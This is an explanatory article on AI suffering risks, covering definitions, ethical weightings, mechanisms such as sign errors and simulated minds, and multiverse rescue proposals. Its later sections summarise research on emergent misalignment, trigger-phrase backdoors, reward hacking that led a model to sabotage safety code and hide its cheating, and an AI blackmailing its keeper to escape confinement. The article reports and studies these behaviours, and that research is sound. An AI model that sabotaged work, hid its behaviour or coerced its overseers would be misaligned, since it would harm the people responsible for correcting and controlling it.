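# Suffering risks from AI, and whether friendly AIs would act against them across the multiverse

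## What suffering risks are and how they differ from extinction risks

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of events that cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts. The concept comes from the study of humanity's long-term future, which has mostly focused on extinction risk, the risk that humanity, or intelligent life from Earth, ceases to exist. S-risks instead concern futures in which intelligent life survives and spreads through space, or leaves behind machines that do, and a great many of the resulting minds suffer severely. These could be animals on other planets or digital minds running on computers, in numbers that Earth could never hold. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is among the most discussed causes, because it could make such populations possible and could itself have goals that take no account of suffering.

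The current text of *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor of the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the standard definition of suffering risks and credits Brian Tomasik with essentially coining the term in 2013. The Center, formerly the Foundational Research Institute, has since tied its work closely to AI. Its *Research* page gives its goal as addressing worst-case risks from the development and deployment of advanced AI.

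### How much suffering counts

"Cosmically significant" is vague, but there are two ways to make it more precise. One is to compare the suffering with Earth's past. Max Daniel's *S-risks* (2017) defines an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering on a cosmic scale, far exceeding all the suffering that has occurred on Earth so far. This test is easy to understand, but a large enough civilisation meets it too easily. Under some versions, which omit the word "severe", even a galaxy-wide utopia counts as an s-risk if its inhabitants have occasional headaches.

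Althaus and Gloor at first also used the comparison with Earth's past suffering. The later definition, in their Center on Long-Term Risk essay as last edited in August 2019, instead refers to cosmically significant amounts of suffering, with significance measured against expected future suffering. To calculate expected suffering, one multiplies the suffering in each possible future by that future's probability and adds up the results. If, for illustration, expected future suffering were a trillion times all the suffering on Earth so far, an event that added a million times Earth's total would easily pass Daniel's test. But it would be only one millionth of expected future suffering, so it probably wouldn't be an s-risk under the later definition.

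This keeps the label for events that could matter to someone deciding what to work on, but it also makes the label depend on a forecast of future suffering. Two people who agree on how much suffering an event would involve can still disagree on whether it is an s-risk. The one who expects more future suffering will count fewer events as s-risks.

Althaus and Gloor also require that the suffering in the baseline be "action-relevant", meaning that present choices could affect it. They note that the suffering people can influence may turn out to be tiny compared with the suffering they cannot. This requirement would normally exclude suffering in a universe that no signal from ours could ever reach, unless someone found a way to affect it.

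### Scope and severity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed sorting risks by scope, or how many individuals a risk affects, and severity, or how bad the outcome is for each of them. Extinction risks and s-risks both fit into this scheme. Daniel used it to introduce s-risks to newcomers, with examples ranging from a road accident to the fate of the universe.

| Example | Scope | Severity |
|---|---|---|
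| A fatal car crash | One person, or a few | Terminal |
| Torture for the rest of one's life, with no escape | One person | Arguably worse than terminal |
| Factory farming | Billions of animals on one planet | Lives so bad that it would be better not to start them |
| Human extinction | Everyone alive and all future human generations | Crushing: everything valuable disappears |
| An s-risk | Sentient life throughout the universe | Everything valuable disappears and a great deal of suffering takes its place |

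Daniel's main example is a story from the television series *Black Mirror*. An operator named Matt wants Greta, a human mind uploaded to a small computer, to work as a virtual butler. When she refuses, he speeds up time for her so that she experiences months of solitary confinement in a few seconds of his time. The severity is extreme, but the story is not an s-risk because its scope is only one person. The same treatment of a vast population of uploaded minds would be an s-risk.

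The bottom row of the grid fits the worst s-risks better than s-risks in general. Daniel himself mentions a future in which suffering fills a quarter of the universe and happiness fills the rest. That future is an s-risk by any of the definitions above, but it still contains plenty of value.

A risk's place at the far corner of the grid does not settle what anyone should do about it, because the grid leaves out how probable the risk is, how much effort would reduce it and how many people are already working on it. Daniel therefore rejects the premise that the best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks, and with it the argument that preventing s-risks is best because they are the worst risks. An s-risk with a probability of zero would deserve no effort, however severe it was.

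### Are s-risks existential risks?

Bostrom defined an existential risk in 2002 as one whose outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction meets the first condition, and a galaxy permanently full of misery would meet the second. *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish, therefore classes s-risks as existential risks. It adds that most existential risks are bad because they would greatly reduce the number of future conscious experiences, whereas s-risks are bad because of the experiences they would create.

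Whether every s-risk is also an existential risk depends on what humanity's "potential" means. In their Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Althaus and Gloor imagine an event that creates 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10<sup>35</sup> happy ones, or one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones. They call this an s-risk but not an existential risk, since civilisation has fulfilled its potential by most accounts. For someone who thinks humanity's real potential is a future without severe suffering, all s-risks are existential risks by definition. The choice of definition matters little in itself. Althaus and Gloor's practical complaint is that people often use "existential risk" as a synonym for "extinction risk", which leaves the quality of the future out of the discussion.

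Extinction and s-risks can occur separately or together:

- **Extinction without an s-risk.** A pandemic kills everyone and nothing replaces us. The loss is total, but no suffering on a cosmic scale follows from it.
- **An s-risk with humans surviving.** A prosperous civilisation settles the galaxy and runs its industry on digital workers. They suffer, and because they cannot put their distress into words, nobody notices.
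- **Both.** An AI that only wants to make paperclips kills humanity for its atoms, then runs enormous numbers of sentient simulations to improve its production.
- **Neither.** Humanity flourishes without severe suffering. A duller case also qualifies: people stay on Earth and carry on much as they do now, with a great deal of suffering but none on a cosmic scale.

The two middle cases assume that a computer program can suffer. According to Daniel, most contemporary views in the philosophy of mind imply that this is possible in principle. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* calls the position philosophically controversial. If computer programs cannot suffer, the range of suffering risks is considerably smaller, but settlers could still spread wild animals, with their hunger, disease and predators, to a great many planets.

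### Why the two aims can call for different work

Some measures reduce both kinds of risk. Greater international stability plausibly makes humanity more likely to survive and also makes its future better if it does. Other measures help with only one. Daniel gives the example of disaster shelters, which may make extinction less likely but, to a first approximation, don't change how the future goes for survivors. His toy example of the opposite case is a superintelligent AI with a built-in shutdown after 1,000 years. The shutdown would hardly help people the AI kills in its first week, but it would end any suffering the AI might otherwise have continued for millions of years.

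A measure against extinction could even make s-risks worse. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Althaus and Gloor raise the possibility that the survivors in those shelters would rebuild a society with worse values and fiercer arms races than ours. They assume this to consider what would follow, and give no evidence for it.

DiGiovanni argues that alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human intent, is neither sufficient nor necessary for avoiding s-risks from AI. Alignment might seem the most likely way to prevent both extinction and s-risks, because an AI that escaped human control could cause extinction and could also create suffering minds whenever they were useful to it.

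Alignment is not enough to prevent suffering risks, because an AI that faithfully carries out human wishes would carry out harmful ones too. People who care little about digital minds could direct an aligned AI to create them in huge numbers and bad conditions. People who love wilderness could have it seed lifeless planets with animals. A cruel dictator would find an obedient AI more useful than a disobedient one. An AI with almost the right values might also, through an error, do more harm than one whose values had nothing to do with ours. This is called a near miss, and progress in alignment that stops short of the goal could make it more likely.

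Alignment may also not be necessary to avoid the worst outcomes. Full alignment may require precise control over a very capable system's goals, whereas avoiding the worst outcomes might require much less, such as an AI that does not seek revenge and can settle disputes with other AIs without carrying out threats. A developer who failed to give an AI human values could still achieve this, which would make astronomical suffering less likely even if the failure were fatal to humanity.

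Alignment could be neither sufficient nor necessary for avoiding s-risks and still reduce them on average, just as a seat belt is neither sufficient nor necessary for surviving a crash. DiGiovanni accepts that solving alignment would remove some dangers and leave people better placed to deliberate about settling space. More contentiously, he judges that the dangers it could increase are large enough to make alignment work unlikely to be "robustly positive" for reducing s-risks. Whether he is right depends on how probable near misses and cruel rulers are, and no one has good figures for either.

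### How much s-risks matter depends on ethics

People who agree on all the facts can still rank s-risks differently because their moral views differ. Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering, above all intense suffering. DiGiovanni explains that these views differ in how much priority they give it. On some, only a much larger amount of good can make up for suffering. On others, including some forms of negative utilitarianism, certain kinds of suffering take absolute precedence, and no amount of happiness can make up for them. A related position, the Asymmetry, holds that bringing a miserable person into existence is bad, while bringing a happy person into existence is at best neutral. Someone can hold the Asymmetry without believing that relieving pain matters more than increasing happiness among people who already exist.

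Classical utilitarians weigh happiness and suffering equally. They can agree that an s-risk would be a catastrophe and still prioritise preventing extinction, if they think s-risks are improbable and a surviving civilisation would probably be very happy.

The disagreement can be stated as an inequality. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay compares the prevention of extinction to buying lottery tickets, where each ticket is a possible future and some of the prizes are horrible. Let H be the happiness one expects the future to contain and S the suffering, and let k be the number of units of happiness that one thinks it takes to counterbalance a unit of suffering. Buying more tickets is then worthwhile only if

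H / S > k.

Suppose, for illustration, that the future holds a hundred units of happiness for every unit of suffering. A classical utilitarian, who weighs the two equally (k = 1), should work to reduce extinction risk. Someone with k = 1,000 should not, and would do better to work on reducing suffering risks. No ratio will persuade those who give some suffering absolute precedence, because they have no finite k. Althaus and Gloor report that some prominent effective altruists put the ratio of expected happiness to expected suffering at 1,000,000 to 1. They consider that far too high, although they agree that expected happiness probably exceeds expected suffering at an equal exchange rate. Since happiness and suffering have no natural units, such a ratio means nothing until someone specifies which experiences count as equal in size.

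If only total suffering counts, then a large enough population living in lifelong bliss, except for one pinprick each, is worse than seven billion people being tortured, which few people can accept. Views that give priority only to intense suffering avoid this objection, but they need a threshold for what counts as intense. The equal-weight view implies that Daniel's universe, in which a quarter of everything is misery, can be good overall if the other three quarters are happy enough. Many people also find this hard to accept.

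One response is to accept that we don't know which view is right and prefer actions that look good on most of them. DiGiovanni thinks this favours work on s-risks, because moral views agree more that severe suffering is bad than they do about what makes a future good. But the same uncertainty is also a reason to prioritise preventing extinction, because humanity can only keep thinking about ethics and correct its mistakes if it survives. DiGiovanni replies that in futures with s-risks, human values tend to no longer guide what happens, so the chance to correct mistakes is lost there too. This weakens the argument but doesn't overturn it, because extinction would also end moral thinking, even if it prevented s-risks.

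Both camps can nevertheless accept that suffering is bad, other things being equal, and that there is good reason to remove a source of it when doing so destroys nothing of value. If some identifiable practice made one being in a hundred miserable in an otherwise splendid future, both would want to end the practice. They would disagree only if the available remedy would also take away the happiness of the other ninety-nine. Althaus and Gloor, who write from the suffering-focused side, therefore urge people worried about s-risks to cooperate with those trying to prevent extinction instead of obstructing them.

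### Friendly, malevolent and indifferent AI

Most scenarios in this literature involve superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in practically every field. Its actions would depend on its goals, and three types of AI are relevant to s-risks. A friendly AI cares about the wellbeing of humans and other sentient beings. A malevolent AI aims to cause suffering, either for its own sake or as a means to some other end, such as extortion. An indifferent AI neither seeks nor avoids suffering, and the usual example is the paperclip maker.

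In *Back to the Future*, Alexey Turchin treats only the first two types, which he calls "benevolent" and "evil", as relevant to suffering. He reasons that indifferent AIs would kill people for their atoms without deliberately hurting them. Daniel agrees that an AI built to cause suffering is very unlikely, so he expects most of the danger to come from elsewhere, including from indifferent AIs that create suffering minds because doing so is useful. If he is right, comparing only friendly and malevolent AIs leaves out much of the suffering that the friendly ones would have to deal with.

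Turchin's interest in the comparison comes from a bold claim about the multiverse, the totality of universes or branches of reality, most of which cannot affect one another. If everything possible exists somewhere in it, then so do malevolent AIs and their victims. Friendly AIs also exist, and Turchin assumes that they are far more common and control far more computing power, perhaps a million times more. They could not communicate, but each could work out what the others would do and take on its share of a common task, which is known as acausal cooperation. Together they would rescue the victims by creating vast numbers of copies of each sufferer's next moment of consciousness, in which the pain stops. They would also outmatch the malevolent AIs or deter them from torturing anyone. Turchin concludes that s-risks are curable, at least in theory, and that fear of them should not hold back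 the development of AI. This conclusion requires that AIs can coordinate without any contact, that a copy made in one universe can bring relief to a person suffering in another, and that the friendly AIs have more resources than everything that produces suffering. Deterrence also requires that a malevolent AI have a reason to care what happens in universes it can never reach.

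## How advanced AI could cause suffering on an astronomical scale

Whether friendly AIs could outmatch all sources of suffering depends on what those sources are. In *A typology of s-risks*, Baumann (2018) sorts suffering risks (s-risks) by mechanism. An s-risk is incidental if the suffering is a side effect of an agent efficiently pursuing another goal. It is agential if an agent causes the suffering on purpose, and natural if the suffering arises without any powerful agent.

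Baumann offers his examples as informed guesses. He warns that vivid scenarios can easily seem more likely than they are, and that all his examples together might account for only a small fraction of s-risks, because nobody has thought of the rest yet. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* instead sorts cases by who is in control: people who misuse AI, an uncontrolled AI with the wrong goals, or an uncontrolled AI that faithfully holds human values which give too little weight to preventing suffering. Baumann's division has the advantage of showing how readily an agent would stop causing suffering. An AI that causes pain as a side effect would accept a painless method that took no more resources, whereas an AI that wants the pain would refuse it.

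### Suffering as a side effect

Baumann uses factory farming as a model for incidental s-risks. Farmers don't want hens to suffer, but the cheapest way to produce eggs makes the hens suffer. Factory farming is still several orders of magnitude too small to be an s-risk.

Advanced AI could make suffering possible on an astronomical scale. Gloor's *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) argues that, for people who prioritize suffering, the main worry about AI is a powerful system with the wrong goals, not human extinction. Sotala and Gloor's *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) describes two ways such a system could create suffering minds even if its goals give no weight to their suffering: suffering subroutines and mind crime.

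A suffering subroutine is a part of a larger computer system that can itself suffer. Suppose an AI is building factories around many stars. Its workers could be robots or programs with no bodies, and it will choose the design that does the job with the fewest resources. Pain evolved in animals because it steers them away from damage, which suggests that it may be the simplest way to do this. If so, the AI could give its workers something like pain. It would then copy the design wherever it had work to do.

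These workers might have few pleasures to make up for their pain. Sotala and Gloor draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions push an animal towards a specific response, such as fleeing, while positive emotions encourage open-ended activity that builds skills, friendships and other resources. An AI that tightly controlled its workers would want the specific responses and have little use for workers with resources of their own. The result could be what Sotala and Gloor call a net suffering outcome, in which more individuals have mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones. If this is true across everyone who will ever live, they call it a pan-generational net suffering outcome.

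This argument assumes that programs, even fairly simple ones, can suffer. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has suggested, fewer useful programs could suffer. The argument also assumes that workers that don't suffer would cost more. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed minds that would never need to suffer because they respond only to differences between degrees of pleasure.

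The mathematics of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards and penalties, gives this idea some support. In a task that never ends, adding the same constant to every reward leaves the best course of action unchanged. A designer could therefore turn every penalty into a reward without changing what the program should do. But this would prevent suffering only if suffering depended on whether the number was positive or negative. If it depended on how the program reacts when things go worse than expected, the change might make no difference. No accepted theory of consciousness settles which of these, if either, is right.

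An AI that cared about some suffering could still build workers that suffer. If it cared only about humans, or about minds sufficiently like theirs, it could overlook the suffering of everything else. Even an AI that counted all suffering might accept some to achieve a larger benefit. Sotala and Gloor consider a classical utilitarian AI that takes literally Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in settling space loses 10<sup>14</sup> potential lives. Spending a year designing painless workers would then lose about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> lives, so the AI would prefer to use suffering workers unless the harm to them outweighed that loss. This AI would fit the description of a friendly AI, because it would care about the wellbeing of all sentient beings, yet it could still cause an s-risk.

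Competition could have the same effect with no single AI in charge. Bostrom imagines an economy of uploaded human minds that work constantly, and points out that anxious or unhappy minds might be more productive. A firm that kept its workers happy would then lose business to one that didn't, even if the owners of both preferred a kinder arrangement. The economist Robin Hanson expects such workers to be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor reply that his forecast depends on happiness and productivity happening to coincide.

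### Simulations that contain minds

An AI might cause suffering in the minds it simulates to get information, which Bostrom calls mind crime. To predict how people will behave, it might simulate them in great detail, put them in different situations and delete them afterwards. To estimate how often intelligent life evolves, and so whether to expect rivals elsewhere in space, it might simulate the history of life on many planets. Each run could repeat hundreds of millions of years of hunger, disease and predation. DiGiovanni adds that the AI might not step in to relieve the animals, because interfering would make the simulation less accurate and would take time and effort.

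This route assumes that a sufficiently detailed copy of a brain's activity has the experiences of that brain. Suffering subroutines require a different assumption, that a worker program can suffer although it may resemble no animal. Someone who thinks that consciousness depends on the pattern of activity, whatever the material, will find suffering in a simulated person easier to accept than pain in a factory-control program. The scenario also assumes that the AI needs such a detailed simulation to predict people. Weather forecasters do well without simulating each molecule of air, and an AI might likewise manage with a coarse model that feels nothing.

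Simulations could also serve as entertainment. Players of computer games commonly kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents, which hurts nobody today because those characters feel nothing. Sotala and Gloor point out that if later games used sentient characters to be more convincing, the victims could greatly outnumber the players.

Once a suffering mind exists as software, the number of such minds can grow quickly. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate by Bostrom that a single star could support 10<sup>25</sup> minds. If, for illustration, one in a billion of these suffered severely, that would be 10<sup>16</sup> minds around one star, or about 150,000 times the 68 billion animals slaughtered for food in 2012. The suffering could also last. DiGiovanni explains that an AI judges proposed changes to its goals by its current goals, so it has reason to prevent changes and to build successors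 with the same goals. An AI that had defeated its rivals and could stop people from altering it might run the same painful processes for as long as it had energy.

### Suffering on purpose

Agential s-risks start with someone who wants others to suffer. The simplest motive is sadism. Cruel people have always existed, but each could hurt only a limited number of victims, and the victims eventually died. A sadist with advanced technology could create new victims as software or heal old ones to hurt them again. Sotala and Gloor describe how this could happen without conquest. The makers of the first superintelligent AI might tell it to give every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what the owners do there. If, for illustration, one person in a million used the gift for torture, eight billion owners would include 8,000 torturers.

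Retribution is a more common motive. Many people believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer beyond what it takes to deter or reform them, while few want strangers to suffer for no reason. DiGiovanni argues that this belief recurs so often in history that it would probably survive into the far future unless people argued against it. Hostility towards outsiders makes it more dangerous, because a group can come to regard everyone on the other side as guilty. Death currently limits every punishment, but a government could remove that limit if it were able to keep prisoners alive indefinitely or copy them.

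Either motive becomes far more dangerous in a ruler whom nobody can remove. DiGiovanni points to evidence that sadism tends to occur together with psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). People with this combination may be unusually keen to gain power and unusually good at gaining it. Past dictators depended on soldiers and officials who could disobey, and no dictator could live forever. AI could replace these soldiers and officials, and an AI with fixed goals could continue a dictator's policies after the dictator's death. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* lists "Evil AI" under AI aligned with malevolent humans, although the paper sets s-risks aside.

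An AI could also acquire cruel goals without a cruel owner. Spite and vengefulness may have evolved because they can help animals compete, and DiGiovanni suggests that training AIs against one another could favour the same traits. Training on human writing could also lead AIs to imitate them, and he gives the vengeful replies of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 as an example. Even AIs with no desire to cause suffering might create it as a threat in a conflict.

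The causes on Turchin's own list are mostly deliberate harm and accidents. His *Mini map of s-risks* gives four ways AI could go wrong. One is a programming error, and another is a "hacker's joke", in which a teenager gives the first powerful AI a stupid goal. The third is Roko's basilisk, a hypothetical AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and didn't help to create it. In the fourth, "indexical blackmail", an AI locked in a computer makes many copies of its keeper and threatens to torture them. The keeper lets it out because he can't tell whether he is the original or a copy. A separate entry covers an AI that tortures humans to gain a bargaining advantage over another AI that cares about them.

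Turchin's list also includes much that Baumann would leave out, such as ageing, death and non-existence. One reader objected that someone who never existed cannot have suffered, and pointed out that the list omitted the spread of wild animals, sentient simulations and suffering subroutines. Turchin replied that he would add the suggestions to the next version. His comparison of friendly with malevolent AIs also leaves out simulations and suffering subroutines.

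### Wild animals on other planets

Wild animals suffer from hunger, disease and predators, and many die young. If a pair of fish produces a thousand young and the population stays the same size, on average 998 of them die before they can replace their parents. How much suffering this involves depends on how early in life fish can feel pain.

A natural s-risk, in Baumann's sense, would exist if such lives were common on many planets. DiGiovanni notes that the Milky Way may contain billions of planets capable of supporting life, and that the lack of signs of alien civilisations doesn't rule out alien animals. Baumann finds natural s-risks less worrying than the other kinds because we have no evidence that life is common elsewhere, and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on this scale.

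People or AIs could also cause suffering by bringing wildlife to lifeless planets. Settlers might introduce plants and animals to create a breathable atmosphere, or because they love wilderness and want more of it. The animals would then suffer from predation, parasites and starvation. Even if the settlers left, the ecosystem would maintain itself for as long as the planet remained habitable, and anyone with the means could repeat the process elsewhere. Baumann classifies this as an incidental s-risk because it begins with an agent's choice, although the animals' experience would be the same as on a planet where life had evolved unaided.

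A powerful civilisation might also find suffering animals and not help them. DiGiovanni gives three possible reasons: it might not care about them, have other priorities, or fear making things worse. He expects better forecasting, helped by AI, to weaken only the last reason.

Baumann, like Althaus and Gloor, sets aside suffering that nobody can affect, such as any that the expansion of the universe has put out of reach. In a footnote he allows for an exception, because some theories of decision-making imply that our choices could matter even in unreachable regions if they are correlated with the choices of agents there. Turchin's proposal relies on that exception.

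### The near miss

An AI could also cause suffering because its makers made a mistake while trying to prevent it. The simplest example of such a near miss is a sign error in a utility function, a formula that gives each possible outcome a score for the AI to maximise.

Suppose an AI can turn a galaxy's resources into one of four worlds. The amounts below are invented. H stands for happiness, S for suffering and P for paperclips. The designers value happiness and want to avoid suffering, so they write V = H − S.

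| World | H | S | P | V = H − S | −V | −P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| Lifeless | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paperclips | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| Torment | 0 | 100 | 0 | −100 | 100 | 0 |

An AI that maximises V chooses flourishing, but if an error reverses the sign, it maximises −V and chooses torment, the worst of the four worlds by the designers' own standard. The error doesn't make the AI less capable, so it uses the same skill and understanding of happiness and suffering to produce torment.

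An AI might have a goal unrelated to human values, such as filling the galaxy with paperclips. Reversing the sign of that goal would make the AI avoid paperclips, but it would value all worlds without paperclips equally, so it would have no reason to prefer one full of torment. Torment on an astronomical scale takes deliberate work, and an AI that only aims to avoid paperclips would probably stop well short of it. A paperclip maximiser could still create workers or simulations that suffer, but reversing the sign would not make suffering its aim, because suffering does not appear in its goal. DiGiovanni similarly argues that most possible goals ignore suffering, so most failures to give an AI human values would not produce an AI that seeks it.

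An essay on Tomasik's website Reducing Suffering concludes that if the sign will flip, describing our values more accurately leads to a worse result. If campaigners persuade people to care about insects, and AI designers then include insects in V, an AI that maximises −V will torment insects as well.

The essay also gives a rough calculation. Let M be the greatest amount of suffering that the reachable universe could contain, and suppose that it will contain a fraction f of that amount if nobody gives AI a concern for suffering. Now give AI that concern, with a probability p that the sign flips. If all goes well, the AI removes all the suffering that would have occurred, which is fM. If the sign flips, suffering rises from fM to M. The expected change in suffering is therefore

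p(1 − f)M − (1 − p)fM = (p − f)M.

Adding the concern does more harm than good whenever p is greater than f. The essay's example sets f at one in a million, so a sign error with a probability of two in a million would be enough. That value of f is a guess, and the formula counts only the best and worst results. Tomasik thinks concern for suffering also leads more people to study these problems, and he doesn't conclude that it is harmful. He is less sure that anyone should write it explicitly into an AI.

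By contrast, someone who wants more of something rare has little to lose from a sign error and a great deal to gain if all goes well. This is true of a paperclip enthusiast, because nearly all possible futures contain few paperclips compared with the number that could exist. It is also true of a person who values only happiness and gives suffering no weight.

A literal sign error might be easy to prevent. Error-correcting memory would fix errors caused by stray cosmic rays, and several teams could write the utility function independently and compare results. Subtler mistakes are harder to catch. In another of Tomasik's examples, people ask an AI to fill space with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong and the creatures suffer from severe depression or anxiety. Each would suffer far less than a victim of −V, because the AI isn't trying to hurt them, but there could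 be vastly many of them.

An AI that learned its values from human behaviour could also learn the wrong ones. Sotala and Gloor recall that some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they thought the improper dreams it might cause mattered more than the mother's pain. An AI that gave such historical attitudes too much weight could spread a recognisably human way of life that contained much needless suffering.

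Near-miss risk would first rise and then fall as alignment research progressed. It would be close to zero with no research, since nobody would be aiming at human values, and zero if the research succeeded perfectly. No one knows which side of the peak we are on. A near miss could also be less bad than a complete failure. Tomasik points out that an AI with slightly distorted human values might still avoid the most extreme agony, while a paperclip AI would not object to simulating it.

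### Keeping AI designs far from the worst outcomes

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes a way to make the worst near misses less likely. He calls an outcome hyperexistential if it is worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He argues that an AI should be designed so that no small change could make it bring about such an outcome. An AI that contains a full description of V fails this test, because changing a single sign would make it maximise −V.

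Yudkowsky first considers adding a decoy, an apparently easy repair. The designers give the AI the utility function U = V + W, where W makes some harmless event the worst possible outcome. His example is a piece of paper with a particular meaningless code on it. If the sign flips, the AI maximises −U. As long as W's penalty for these papers is large enough, the AI scores higher by printing them than by tormenting anyone, so it fills the universe with paper, which would be no worse than filling it with paperclips.

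The repair fails while the sign is still correct, because an AI that maximises U would try to prevent the papers from existing. It can work out that nobody would bother to make them if U didn't penalise them, so its safest course is to build a successor whose utility function leaves out W. The decoy would then be missing if a sign error occurred later. Yudkowsky suggests penalising a harmless event that would sometimes happen anyway, so that deleting W would no longer prevent it. The penalty would have to be small enough that the AI didn't spend all its effort preventing the event.

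Yudkowsky's preferred solution is to build an early AI without the information that distinguishes fates worse than death from death itself. The AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid affecting anything else unless its operators had approved the effect. People who labelled its training examples would mark both death and fates worse than death as "bad". Reversing the AI's goal might then kill everyone, but the reversed goal would not favour torment over death. Yudkowsky accepts that this doesn't protect against extinction, since a small change could turn any AI strong enough to save the world into one that could destroy it. Outcomes worse than extinction are a much smaller target, so he thinks designers can stay well clear of them.

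An AI designed this way would be unable to make some distinctions that matter. One reader pointed out in a comment below Yudkowsky's text that an AI that gives death and torment the same label would not care which it brought about if it had to choose. Another reader doubts that an AI can learn what people value without learning what they dread, since valuing freedom from pain means preferring it to pain. The proposal also rules out early AIs that learn human values in full, so it would delay the kind of friendly AI that Turchin's coalition requires.

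The strict version is even harder to achieve with current language models, because developers train them on huge amounts of human writing, which includes detailed descriptions of torture and of what people fear most. A model trained this way will inevitably have that information, so its developers can at most keep it out of the model's goals. Experiments on language models give some idea of how easily training can go wrong there.

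### Evidence from language models

A sign error of this kind has already occurred. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to write text that people liked (OpenAI, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences*, 2019). People compared samples of its writing, a second model learned to predict their ratings, and the predicted rating served as the reward.

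If r is the predicted rating, K a measure of how far the model's writing has moved from that of the original GPT-2, and β a positive number, the intended goal was to maximise

r − βK.

The second term, the penalty, keeps the text natural, because a model trained only for high ratings can drift into nonsense. During one run, a code change introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model behaved as if it were maximising −r − βK. It learned to write fluent English that would get the lowest possible ratings, a result the researchers described as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". Raters had instructions to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

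The incident shows that a single mistake can reverse a learned goal while leaving a system's competence intact, and can go unnoticed for a whole training run. It doesn't show how often this would happen in a more powerful system, where developers would have stronger reasons to check. The harm was also limited to what the raters had been told to mark down, because the model was maximising predicted bad scores and had no concept of suffering to maximise.

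Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that training a model to write insecure code could also make it hostile to humans. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the assistant didn't mention. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. A version of the paper published in *Nature* in January 2026 reported rates of up to 50% in some models.

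Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The flaws alone were therefore not enough, and the model seems to have learned from the apparent intention to deceive a user. In another version, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. This model then gave hostile answers to other questions when the phrase was present and seemed normal otherwise.

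Later experiments made the effect stronger and began to explain it. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity that corresponded to a toxic character and helped to produce the hostile answers. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found that a model learns to be harmful in general more easily than it learns to give bad advice on medicine alone.

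These results support one part of the worry about near misses. A model that has learned to be helpful has evidently also learned what the opposite would be like, and training on a narrow task can move it in that direction. But an AI that wanted to cause suffering would do more than write answers in favour of enslaving humanity. It would choose harm in many different situations, including those where nothing in the prompt suggested playing a villain. It would carry out plans over many steps, sacrifice other goals to cause harm, and resist attempts to change its goal. The models in these experiments fall well short of that. The first GPT-4o model answered normally most of the time, a trigger phrase could switch the hostility on and off, and a small amount of retraining removed it. The models' answers also mixed domination, deceit and dangerous advice, with no consistent aim of making anyone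 suffer.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on real programming tasks, then trained it on those tasks. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways it had not been trained to. When asked to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but some of the misbehaviour persisted when it carried out tasks on its own. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of the wider misbehaviour. The sabotage is better evidence of a goal than a hostile remark, because the model had to act and because safety training did not fully remove the misbehaviour. But the model appeared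 to be trying to avoid detection and keep earning rewards. That resembles the indifferent AI, which harms people when they are in its way, more than the malevolent AI that Turchin's coalition would have to fight.

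## Why some authors think such outcomes are unlikely, and the replies

### Suffering as a small target

The simplest reason to think s-risks improbable is that an AI could have any of a vast number of goals, and very few of them require anyone to suffer. Daniel raises the objection to his own view that a universe full of suffering is a fairly specific outcome, so one might expect it only if someone deliberately aimed for it, and almost nobody would. DiGiovanni, citing Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), mentions as general grounds for doubt that there is no direct evidence of s-risks and that most intelligent agents have reasons to shape the future towards something other than suffering. Turchin thinks malevolent AIs in particular are very rare, because producing one would take an unlikely mistake, such as a reversed sign.

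Very good futures, like very bad ones, are a small share of the possible futures, but many people are trying to bring about a very good one, and hardly anyone wants a galaxy full of suffering. If no other factors matter, very bad futures are less likely than very good ones, and most failures to reach a good future lead to a universe with little feeling of any kind.

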